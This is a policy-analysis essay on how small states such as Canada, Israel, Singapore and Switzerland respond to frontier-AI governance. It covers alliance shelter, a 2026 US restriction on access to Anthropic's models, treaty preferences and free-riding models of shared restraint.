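Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a formal offer of AI shelter. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the founding declaration with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration's most valuable promise is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to frontier models. Members also encourage joint investment among their companies.

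In return, members agree to tighten investment security, work together against dumping and overcapacity, and build networks and data centres they trust. They also accept that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China, but a member that took these commitments seriously would probably buy less Chinese equipment.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 deals more with protection and less with access. In the text reproduced by Tulsa Today, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but do not commit to providing any. They also affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This sounds like an alliance, but no clause obliges the United States to help a member whose power grid or ports come under attack. A proposed working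 group on security and resilience could develop such help later.

In Thorhallsson's terms, the two declarations offer some shelter before a crisis and almost none during or after one. They also have few drawbacks, though a signatory can expect some displeasure from Beijing. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the San Francisco text, objected to closed and exclusive groupings. American officials had said Pax Silica aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", by which they meant reliance on suppliers who could use their position to apply pressure, and in June 2026 it became clear that the United States could be such a supplier.

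### The restriction of June 2026

Anthropic had just released two models. Fable 5, for the general public, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, intended for vetted cyber defenders, is the same system with some of the safeguards removed.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling the models for all its customers, including Americans. The government apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique for doing so was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

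No ally could have predicted the directive from existing law. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export.

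On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions, to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

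None of these accounts names an allied government that kept access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Some organisations kept the earlier version, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* identifies two, Cisco and Dragos, both American companies. At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Project Glasswing. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get access.

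The restriction took away parts of all three kinds of shelter by stopping commercial use, withholding a tool for cyber defence and keeping foreign researchers from models they had helped to build. It also made no distinction between friends and rivals. Citizens of Israel and Singapore, which belonged to Pax Silica, were treated the same as citizens of Canada and Switzerland, which apparently did not. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models.

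Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* describes alarm among public figures in Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands, who called access to frontier models critical infrastructure that their countries needed to control better. Yet the EU joined the American Pax Silica initiative less than two weeks after losing access to the models, presumably because no other supplier could offer as much. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when the restriction was still in force.

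Companies, as well as Washington, can withhold a model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model before its September release, although similar American organisations could. Shelter theorists think of patrons as states or international organisations, but in AI a small state may need the goodwill of both a company and its government.

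### Why a sheltered state would follow its patron

A simple inequality shows how the prediction follows from the theory. Let S be the value a government places on its shelter, p the increase in the chance of losing that shelter if it signs an agreement its patron opposes, and G its gain from signing. The government signs only if

G > p × S.

If a small state signs without its patron, its gain from the agreement, G, is modest because the patron's AI companies remain outside it. The value of its shelter, S, can be very large. If a government values its shelter at a hundred times what it would gain by signing, a rise of just over one percentage point in the risk of losing that shelter is enough to deter it from signing. Once the patron joins, G rises because the agreement covers the patron's companies, and staying out now puts the shelter at risk. A sheltered state should therefore stay out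 while its patron does and sign soon after its patron signs.

The weak point is p. In June the Commerce Department showed that a patron can withdraw AI shelter, but it did not do so to punish anyone's diplomacy. If Washington may cut off an ally however it behaves, loyalty protects it less, and its government has more reason to look for alternatives, as Iceland did. There is also little sign that Washington punishes governments for signing declarations it dislikes. Singapore, Australia and the UAE endorsed the Call for Control in September, and eight weeks later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with all three.

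So p is probably close to zero for a declaration, but it would be much higher for a treaty that required members to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres full of American chips. The record so far is only a mild test of the prediction, because a government that breaks with Washington over a declaration might not do so over a treaty.

### Israel

Israel fits the prediction best, mainly because its conduct changed when American policy did. In 2024, under President Biden, Israel and the United States both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. In 2025, under President Trump, neither signed the Paris summit statement. Benjamin Netanyahu led Israel's government both times, so a change of leader cannot explain the shift. This comparison rests on only two texts, however, and they differ in content.

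Israeli officials call the relationship "Collaborative Sovereignty" rather than dependence. Israel National News explains the term as countries protecting their technology together while relying less on external suppliers, which makes sense only if the United States does not count as external. At the San Francisco meeting, Israel also presented a model that other members could adopt for using AI to strengthen the economy, developed by its National Institute for Impact-Driven Artificial Intelligence. This fits the shelter theorists' view that the weaker party can contribute something of value and keep a good deal of control.

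Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after it and everyone else lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Either Israel values the shelter too much to give it up over such a short interruption, or the interruption did little harm.

A simpler explanation is that Israel's leaders want rapid AI development for their own reasons, including defence, and would avoid restraint whatever Washington did. The two explanations lead to different predictions only if the United States starts to favour limits. That is no longer a remote possibility, since VOA reports that American and Chinese officials planned to use November's summit in Shenzhen to work out ways to warn each other of AI safety problems. If those talks ever led to a restraint agreement, shelter theory implies that Israel would follow the United States into it.

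The United States helped create the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressed Israel to sign it in the late 1960s, but Israel refused and kept American support. Israel therefore seems more likely to follow the United States out of an agreement than into one, at least if its leaders regard the technology as vital to the country's survival.

### Canada and Cohere

Canada should fit the theory even better, because it depends on the United States for both trade and defence. But it signed the Call for Control and the Paris Call when the United States did not, so the theory's simple prediction fails. Canada signed partly because the texts demanded little of it, and a loss of trust in the United States may also have contributed.

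Canada has been looking for other partners. In February 2026 it signed a joint declaration on AI with Germany, and the two governments launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for cooperation among trusted partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The search therefore began before the Fable order, which came four months after the declaration. But Canada is also a guest in the American initiative, along with the EU and Taiwan, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

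Canada is also building a substitute at home. Global News reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney said of his AI policy that Canada was not waiting for the future of AI "to be decided somewhere else". His government's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere fits that policy. If Washington again cut off foreign users, Canadian ministries and companies could turn to a supplier under Canadian law.

Thorhallsson would probably doubt that this is enough. An older school of small-state research, associated with Peter Katzenstein, held that small states could cushion shocks through their domestic institutions. Thorhallsson replied that they also need an outside protector. Cohere's models are below the frontier, so they could replace an American model for office work but probably not for finding software flaws as Mythos does. The company also needs advanced chips, and the leading designs are American,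 so the investment protects Canada against losing access to models but not to hardware.

Canada's investment in Cohere could also make it less willing to accept strict limits. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training is low enough to cover the kind of models Cohere builds. A Canadian government without a stake in such a company would give up little by signing, but this one would be restricting a firm in which it has invested heavily. That gives Canada a reason to agree with Washington about strict limits, even though Cohere also gives it more freedom to disagree.

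### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore partly fits the theory. Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson counted it as a success for their approach, and its membership of Pax Silica looks like a search for economic shelter, since its data centres need American chips. But Singapore also signed the Call for Control and the Paris summit statement, neither of which the United States signed, so it does not simply follow its patron. Its ties with China probably explain this independence.

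Switzerland has no military patron, so the theory makes only a weak prediction about it, but it does depend on the American market. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026), dated 29 June, announced further steps under a trade framework with the United States, one day before Washington lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Trade pressure might make Switzerland wary of offending Washington over AI, though no public evidence connects the two.

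Switzerland is moving closer to the EU on security. In March 2026 it signed a non-binding declaration with the EU on foreign and security policy (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Switzerland steps up cooperation with EU on foreign and security policy*, 2026). It has also decided to join an EU project that links cyber training ranges (ThePrint, *Neutral Swiss to join two EU security cooperation projects*). But Switzerland did not follow the European Commission into the Call for Control at the launch, which is evidence against the EU acting as its patron in AI.

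### Organisations as an alternative

An international organisation can shelter a small state without tying it to a single government. In *Do Small States Need 'Alliance Shelter'?*, Thorhallsson and Bailes (2017) identified NATO, the EU, the United States and the rest of the United Kingdom as possible providers of shelter for an independent Scotland. They warned that shelter from each would have its own drawbacks.

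In AI, organisations can supply some kinds of shelter better than others. The EU can run cyber exercises, fund research and let scientists move between countries. It could not give its members access to Mythos when Washington refused, because its own agency had lost access too. An alliance of middle powers such as Canada and Germany has the same problem until one of its members can build a frontier model or the chips to run one.

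A restraint agreement could itself provide shelter if both great powers joined. MIRI's draft favours chip sales between members, so an American official could not cut off a member as easily as Lutnick cut off foreign users in June. But the technology would still come mostly from the United States and China, which would also control the agreement's council. The agreement would therefore protect a small member better against one great power acting alone than against both acting together.

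## Why small states want binding rules, and when they avoid them

A restraint agreement could protect a small state from a great power only if the great power followed it. Many scholars think weak states value binding rules more than strong states do, because weak states fare better when disputes are settled by rules than by strength. If they are right, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland should want a treaty on frontier AI, not just declarations. But they have mostly settled for declarations, and in November 2026 the Swiss government opposed a proposal to seek a treaty.

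### What rules do for the weaker party

Suppose Switzerland objects to an American refusal to sell it chips. With no agreement in force, Swiss officials can ask for an exemption and offer something in return, but Washington decides. Under a treaty that lists the permitted grounds for refusing a sale, they can argue that the refusal breaks an obligation. The United States might still refuse, but that would damage its credibility with every other party to the treaty.

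Procedure also helps small states. Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, whatever its size. Costa Rica could not have won a trade war with the United States, but when it challenged American limits on its underwear exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the adjudicators applied the text of the trade agreements, and Costa Rica won in 1997.

Keohane argued in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* that states with no influence on their own can use international organisations to shape shared ideas of proper conduct. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he added that institutions give members information about whether the others are keeping their promises. For AI, this information may be the larger benefit. Singapore has no good way to watch data centres in Texas or Guizhou, but it could read an inspector's report on them.

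The economic argument starts from Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985), a study of seven small European countries, including Switzerland. Large countries can use tariffs to push the costs of economic change onto foreigners. Small countries import too much to do this and have more to fear from retaliation, so they keep their markets open and compensate the people at home who lose out. They benefit from trade rules that stay the same when a foreign government changes.

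UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. UVEK and EDA, the Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs, wrote the original paper for the cabinet in June 2025. They feared that talk of an AI race and measures such as American chip export controls would help divide the world into spheres of influence. They wanted Switzerland to demonstrate the advantages of a rules-based economic order and help build international AI governance that would also serve Swiss economic interests.

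Katzenstein described Switzerland as a liberal version of the small-state model, in which internationally minded companies have great influence and the government intervenes little. So a Swiss government could want a treaty that guarantees access to chips but dislike one that regulates companies.

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a leading state would accept binding rules. After a major war, the winner has more power than it will probably have later. It can offer to limit how it uses that power if weaker states accept an order that it largely designs. The winner then spends less on coercion and keeps some of its advantages after its lead shrinks, while the weaker states have less reason to fear domination or abandonment. The bargain is harder to reach in AI because there are two leading states, and a government that expects its lead to grow has little reason to lock in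 its current position.

Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) gives small states a more active role. It argues that the Scandinavian countries changed international expectations about the environment, conflict resolution and aid, partly by offering their own practice as a model. Norway's role in launching the Call for Control fits this account. So does the career of Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador whom *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026) introduces as a former chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI. But the method requires a domestic example, which is awkward for a government that has no AI law.

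### Why the preference may be weak

Antigua and Barbuda also won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling in 2005. The United States did not open its market, and the WTO eventually allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. But a country of fewer than 100,000 people can do little harm to the American economy, and a ruling against a great power is worth much less to a small state that has to rely on that power to carry it out.

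According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy researcher Anton Leicht makes a stronger claim about AI, that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. Schwab and colleagues agree that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but they think these countries can build the systems such treaties would need, such as testing and incident reporting.

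Equal votes also give small states less influence than they appear to. Diana Panke's research on small states in the European Union and the UN found that small delegations are less active in negotiations because they have fewer experts and often lack timely instructions from home. They can compensate by concentrating on a few subjects and forming coalitions. Even wealthy Switzerland faces some of this pressure. The Swiss Federal Administration's *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk* provides for outside experts to support it in international processes on AI. A treaty that technical committees revise every few months would favour governments with officials to spare.

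Small states also resist rules that would harm their interests. Switzerland defended bank secrecy against foreign tax authorities for decades and gave way largely under American pressure. The wider treaty record is just as mixed. In this table, "yes" means a state is a party to the treaty.

| Treaty | US / China | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes / Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
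| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | No / Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | No / No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | No / No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No / No | No | No | No | No |

Canada and Switzerland generally join treaties, even when the great powers do not. Canada organised the negotiations that produced the mine ban treaty. Israel joined none of the five treaties, which suggests that its security concerns usually outweigh any general preference for rules.

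Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have no nuclear weapons to give up, yet none of them has joined the 2017 treaty banning such weapons. Switzerland voted for the text, Singapore abstained, and Canada stayed away from the negotiations. Their reluctance is surprising if small states most want treaties that bind others more than themselves. However, the nuclear-armed states were not going to join, so the treaty would not have bound the states that mattered. Joining could also have caused trouble with partners, particularly for Canada, which relies on American nuclear protection through NATO.

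The general prediction is that small states prefer a treaty to a declaration, most of all when the treaty binds other states more than themselves. The nuclear case suggests that this preference also depends on whether those other states are willing to join.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. According to an EU proposal published by the Austrian Parliament, the organisation's AI committee drafted the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, and the text is legally binding. The convention is the best available test of the prediction, although it deals with how AI affects people's rights and does not limit what developers may build.

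The convention requires each party to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must assess the risks and effects of AI systems. People whose rights a system has significantly affected must have a way to complain, and each government must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Parties report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The convention has no court and no system of fines.

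Negotiators left governments a good deal of room:

- For private companies, a government can apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.
- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law.
- National defence lies wholly outside the convention.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

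The research exemption is the most important one for frontier AI, because a company could train an extremely capable model without coming under the convention. The security exemptions matter most for Israel because they exclude many of the uses its government would least like others to examine. Israel could therefore sign a binding treaty without accepting much constraint on its army or intelligence services.

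Signing the convention does not bind a state. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. None had done so by mid-2025. It is unclear whether Canada or Israel has ratified since then.

Switzerland plans to ratify but has to change its law first. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, it must introduce a system of impact assessments for AI. Authorities would quickly sort uses into low and high risk and carry out a fuller assessment only where they saw signs of danger. Datenrecht.ch also reports that the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, expects the rules to apply mainly to public bodies, and to private ones where fundamental rights are at stake, and that the justice ministry was due to publish a draft for consultation at the end of 2026. Parliament would then have to debate it and voters could demand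 a referendum, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

Singapore's absence is weak evidence about its preferences, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and states that took part in the drafting could sign the convention. Other states can join by invitation once it is in force.

The three governments that could sign the treaty did, as the prediction implies. But the treaty requires little of private companies and exempts national security, and at least one of the three is taking years to ratify it. This is evidence that small states accept binding rules when the rules impose little burden on them.

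### Switzerland's two answers on severe risks

Swiss members of parliament created a better test in autumn 2026, because they filed motions that offered the government a treaty and something short of one at the same time. The Federal Council first recommends accepting or rejecting a motion, and is instructed to act on it if both chambers of parliament pass it.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories submitted the motion for a treaty. They wanted the government to use the Geneva AI summit of June 2027 to start an international process towards an agreement to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The agreement was to be as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although Inside IT reports that the Council partly shared the concern behind it.

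Members of all six parliamentary groups submitted a second set of identical motions. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* gives their title, which translates as "Shaping international AI safety with a Swiss claim to leadership". They ask the government to do three things, according to cash.ch:

1. Work actively at the summit for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what the models can do and their effects.
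2. Support an international network that provides shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification.
3. Strengthen Swiss projects that supply technical infrastructure.

The Federal Council was ready to accept these motions and gave no reasons. The National Council, the lower chamber, decides next, and no vote has been reported.

This appears to contradict the prediction. Switzerland, a small state with a long legal tradition, was offered a binding agreement that would mostly constrain American and Chinese companies, and it chose standards without legal force. The contrast is a little less sharp because the accepted motions ask for verification, which many treaties lack. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that the people who wrote the motions wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent.

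In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey compares Geneva's possible role in AI with Basel's in banking. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force of their own, but they have changed how banks operate because regulators in the large financial centres write them into national law. A Geneva standard for AI could work the same way, but only if American and Chinese regulators adopted it.

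The government's wider position helps explain its choice. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, wants minimal international regulation. In July he said the UN should propose this minimum and the industry should mainly set up a system to certify companies for good practice (cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*). He would regret it if the summit centred on the risks of AI. He also doubted that a small country could do much, saying the United States would not wait for Switzerland's recommendations and then follow them.

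Rösti kept his position in September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (cash.ch) reports that he still favoured regulation, so long as it was minimal and did not hinder innovation. According to Blick (2026), he thought too many rules could keep companies away from Switzerland, and that the country's direct democracy could absorb some of the risks without them. Beyond the Council of Europe convention, he wanted companies to set their own standards for trustworthy use. He also expected the summit to produce a joint declaration.

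Rösti's arguments are those of a government competing for investment, and they closely match Katzenstein's picture of Switzerland. They also show a weakness in the usual theory, which treats a small state as a potential victim of strong ones, because Switzerland could also host the companies that a treaty would regulate.

The government may instead have wanted the United States to take part. American officials had rejected new structures of global governance for AI only weeks earlier, and a host that had promised to seek a treaty might have found it harder to attract them. *Geneva as a stage*, an interview from the Swiss academy of engineering (SATW), presents Switzerland as a fair mediator between the major blocs with a "middle way" on regulation. Without the government's reasons, it is hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

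Andrey says the Federal Council has become more ambitious after some early hesitation. Even if parliament also passed the treaty motion, the Council might not follow it. In 2018 both chambers passed a motion telling the Council to sign and ratify the nuclear weapons ban, but in 2024 the Council again decided not to join.

### Singapore and Canada: international safeguards, voluntary rules at home

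Singapore has no general objection to treaties, and binding rules at sea benefit it greatly while restricting it little. Its diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the last stage of the negotiations on the law of the sea, which protects passage through the straits that the country's port depends on. Another Singaporean, Rena Lee, chaired the talks that produced the High Seas Treaty in 2023.

According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong cited cross-border risks when he endorsed the Call for Control, and said that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". At home, his government relies mainly on guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) recommends testing, incident reporting and clear lines of responsibility, but it is voluntary. So is AI Verify, a set of tools companies can use to test their own systems. Singapore has some binding rules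 for narrow problems, such as a 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates.

A reasonable explanation for this difference is that developers abroad train the models that worry Wong most, while a Singaporean law would apply mostly to companies that use those models in Singapore. International safeguards would apply to the developers. This fits the idea that small states favour rules that bind others more than themselves. But the statement Wong signed has no legal force, and he has not offered to impose demanding rules on local companies.

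Canada came closer to a binding law. In June 2022 the government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with duties for companies that developed or operated high-impact systems. While the bill was pending, the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which Cohere signed. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Federal departments must still assess the effects of automated decisions before relying on them, so Canada could meet much of the public-sector part of the Council of Europe convention without great difficulty.

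Canada's international commitments therefore go further than its domestic law. It has no general AI statute to enforce the compliance it promised in the Paris Call. By Ingebritsen's reasoning, this weakens Canada as a promoter of norms because it cannot offer other governments a working example.

Canada and Singapore are not unusual. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated. Israel also chose flexible, sector-by-sector regulation in its 2023 AI policy. If governments in this position preferred law to voluntary standards on principle, more of them would presumably have passed laws.

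### The condition the prediction needs

The prediction holds for these four countries only under two conditions. They are likely to prefer binding rules when the great powers will probably accept them and when compliance would not much restrict their own companies or armed forces. The law of the sea roughly met both conditions for Singapore. The treaty motion met neither for Rösti, who expected the United States to go its own way and worried about driving companies out of Switzerland.

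Where negotiators set a computing limit would decide who bears the cost. Apertus, the open language model that Swiss universities trained on the Alps supercomputer, shows how much this matters. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the two figures by six:

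6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training Apertus, the Swiss model, took about six times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty allows, so the treaty would forbid Switzerland to train another model like it. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would allow the Swiss project and still apply to the largest American and Chinese training runs. Switzerland could support the higher limit with almost no effect on its own researchers, and Canada could do so with almost no effect on Cohere.

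## Free-riding and the cost of restraint

A high ceiling on training would barely restrict Swiss and Canadian researchers. But someone would still have to pay for inspectors, testing laboratories and intelligence on evaders, and that spending would make every country safer, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and small states have an incentive to free-ride on it.

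### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

In the early 1960s the smaller members of NATO spent a lower share of their income on defence than the United States did. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that national interest was enough to explain this gap, which some observers had blamed on irresponsible allies. An alliance cannot easily deny protection to a member that has not paid, and protecting one more member usually costs the others very little.

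Two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, pay the same price for military forces. Alone, each buys defence until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. Big Atlantis stops at a higher level because it has more to protect. Once they are allies, each also benefits from the other's forces, so both have more defence than they would pay for and cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to the amount it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants to pay for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

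A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each state's payoff is

a·ln(G) − g,

where g is its own contribution, G is the sum of both contributions, and a is how much it values the good. Let a be 10 for the large state and 1 for the small one. An extra unit brings a state a benefit of a/G and costs it 1, so it keeps contributing until G equals a. The large state therefore provides 10. At that point another unit would be worth only 0.1 to the small state, which contributes nothing.

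The small state receives one-eleventh of the benefit and contributes nothing. Yet the good is only slightly undersupplied, because a total of 11 would be best for the two states together. If restraint worked like this, free-riding by small states would be unfair to the large ones but do little harm.

The real imbalance should be less extreme, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser found that this reduces the imbalance without removing it.

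### What NATO members paid

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was statistically significant, and differences in income per head did not explain it.

They also looked at NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost, so a small country could not wait for a large one to build them. The last column below shows each member's infrastructure payments in 1960 relative to its national income, with the American rate set at 1.

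| | Defence spending as share of GNP, 1964 | Infrastructure payments relative to income, 1960 (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 1.0 |
| Portugal | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| Canada | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| Norway | 3.9% | 7.1 |
| Luxembourg | 1.7% | 4.9 |

Canada was NATO's second-richest member per head but spent less than half the American share of its income on defence, while paying for shared infrastructure at more than twice the American rate. Olson and Zeckhauser note that the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave those countries an extra reason to pay. Canada got no such facilities, so the percentages that members had agreed to pay better explain its contribution.

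Portugal was poor and small but spent heavily on defence, probably because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Its army served a national purpose as well as the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some disagreement among allies can, oddly, help an alliance, because members with their own purposes maintain larger forces.

Later researchers have found free-riding more easily than a link between free-riding and country size. Large countries have wider interests and would probably spend more on defence even if nobody were free-riding, which makes the link hard to test. Neumayer and Plumper (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, avoided this problem by studying growth in spending instead of its level. They estimated how each smaller NATO ally responded to American and Soviet military growth between 1956 and 1988. Most of these allies free-rode, but the smallest did so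 no more than the others.

The effect also seems to be partial and slow. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates that when all of a NATO member's allies permanently raise their defence spending by 1 percent, the member cuts its own by only about 0.02 percent immediately and by 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years. *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (Kim and Sandler, 2024) also counted foreign aid and UN peacekeeping as contributions and still found free-riding.

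Other results are less favourable to the theory. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that rich allies bore poor allies' share of the burden before 2010. Joshua Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the allies' combined GDP free-rode, according to Poliscidata's summary of his work, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group Alley belonged to, suggests that security may not be a pure public good or that allies bargain over who pays. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* calls the evidence on size "mixed at best".

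Barbara Elias collected 144 requests that the United States made to local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode on 45 percent of the requests, and the likelihood of free-riding depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Nobody can exclude Switzerland from the benefit of a world without uncontrolled superintelligence, but a coalition could stop it from buying chips.

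### When one defector can undo a ban

The Atlantis model adds contributions together, so a large state's contribution can make up for a small state's. This does not work for some shared benefits. If several landowners each build a stretch of a flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects all of them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule and wrote it as X = min(xᵢ) in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), meaning everyone gets an amount equal to the smallest contribution.

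If the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example but G is the smaller of the two contributions, the small state now raises its contribution only to 1, where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. The large state would like 10, but anything it adds above 1 is wasted, so it also stops at 1.

They could do much better together. Their combined payoff is 11·ln(G) − 2G, because both must now contribute to every unit, and it is highest at G = 5.5.

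| | Sum rule | Weakest link, no deal | Weakest link, joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state contributes | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Small state contributes | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Large state's payoff | 13.0 | −1.0 | 11.5 |
| Small state's payoff | 2.3 | −1.0 | −3.8 |

Moving from 1 to 5.5 leaves the small state about 2.8 worse off, so it will refuse unless someone pays it at least that much. The large state gains about 12.5, so any payment between 2.8 and 12.5 leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the net gain equally, the small state receives about 7.7, and both end with a payoff of 3.9. The small state does better than it did by free-riding under the sum rule, although it values the good only a tenth as much as the large state.

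A small state's low stake in the outcome, which let it free-ride before, now gives it bargaining power. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed something similar in NATO. A large ally that threatens to withhold its contribution mostly hurts itself, and even if the threat works, it can expect only a little more from a small partner.

This bargaining power has limits. If five small states could each hold out for 2.8, paying them all would cost 14, more than the 12.5 the large state gains, and the parties would have to settle for less restraint. The large state could also threaten sanctions instead of paying. A small state that would lose more than 2.8 from a sanction will comply without payment.

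Laboratory evidence supports part of this account. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the sum and weakest-link rules with a "best-shot" rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. As they expected, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. However, governments bargaining over a treaty have more ways to pressure one another than volunteers in an experiment.

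### Which rule fits AI

A ban on superintelligence looks like a weakest-link good, because one project that ignored it could make everyone else's restraint pointless. But the example assumed that both states lose the same amount through restraint, whereas a state that trains no frontier models loses very little by giving them up.

If each unit cost the small state 0.1 instead of 1, it would go up to 10 without any payment. That is also the most the large state wants and the best level for the two together. The small state would lose its bargaining power because it would have nothing expensive to withhold. A promise from Singapore never to train a frontier model would therefore earn it very little.

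Other kinds of help follow different rules:

| What a small state could contribute | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Not training frontier models | Weakest link, at almost no cost | It complies, and can ask for little in return |
| Refusing to host evaders, their chips or their researchers | Weakest link, at some cost in investment and jobs | It can ask for compensation |
| Money and staff for inspections and testing | Sum | It leaves most of the cost to others |
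| A better method for testing models | Close to best-shot | It waits for the best laboratory to publish |

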